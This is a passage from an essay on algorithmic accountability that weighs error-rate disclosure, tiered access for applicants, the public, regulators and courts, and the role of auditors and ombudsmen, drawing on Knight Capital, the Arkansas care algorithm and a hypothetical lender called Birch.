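The proposal targets deliberate secrecy, but an operator cannot disclose a rule it does not know. Knight Capital could not have disclosed Power Peg, and the firm's error rates would have looked normal until the morning of the accident.

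The duty to measure errors would help more where a fault affects decisions every day. In Arkansas, checking a sample of cases could have shown that people with cerebral palsy were getting too few hours of care, but only if someone had compared results by diagnosis, since comparing them by race or sex might not have revealed the problem. The duty would also prevent operators from avoiding bad figures by not calculating them.

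Error rates, like an audit of a single firm, would also miss harm that comes from several firms' programs interacting, as in the Flash Crash.

### Who should see what

Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to decide what an operator must disclose, to whom and when. For Birch, the division might look like this:

| Audience | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own data and the main reasons for refusal | Correct a mistake or become a better borrower |
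| Public | Error rates, results by group, sources of data and the model's purpose | Judge whether the system is acceptable |
| Regulator or independent auditor | The formula, code and test records | Check Birch's explanation |
| Court and experts bound to confidentiality | Whatever the dispute requires | Decide one person's case |

Birch could start with the public information and disclose more only if that information raised doubts. Versions of this approach already exist. The EU's highest court lets a regulator or judge examine trade secrets before deciding what an applicant may see, and India requires exchanges to approve trading algorithms whose logic investors cannot see.

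An intermediary can also fail the public. A company may choose a lenient auditor. A regulator may overlook problems, as New York's did with hiring audits, or become too close to the industry. Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking at how auditors are paid, and perhaps giving groups that represent affected people a legal duty of loyalty to those people.

The law rules out the simplest remedy for the bank customer who sold a car, which is to tell them about the report. The bank could still publish how often its checks flag innocent people, and a supervisor could examine the rules in private. Cofone and Strandburg suggest an oversight body or ombudsman for cases where disclosure would ruin an accurate check, much as a magistrate reviews a search warrant without warning the suspect. An ombudsman with access to the bank's file could ask the customer to prove where the money came from and tell the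 bank to reopen the account.
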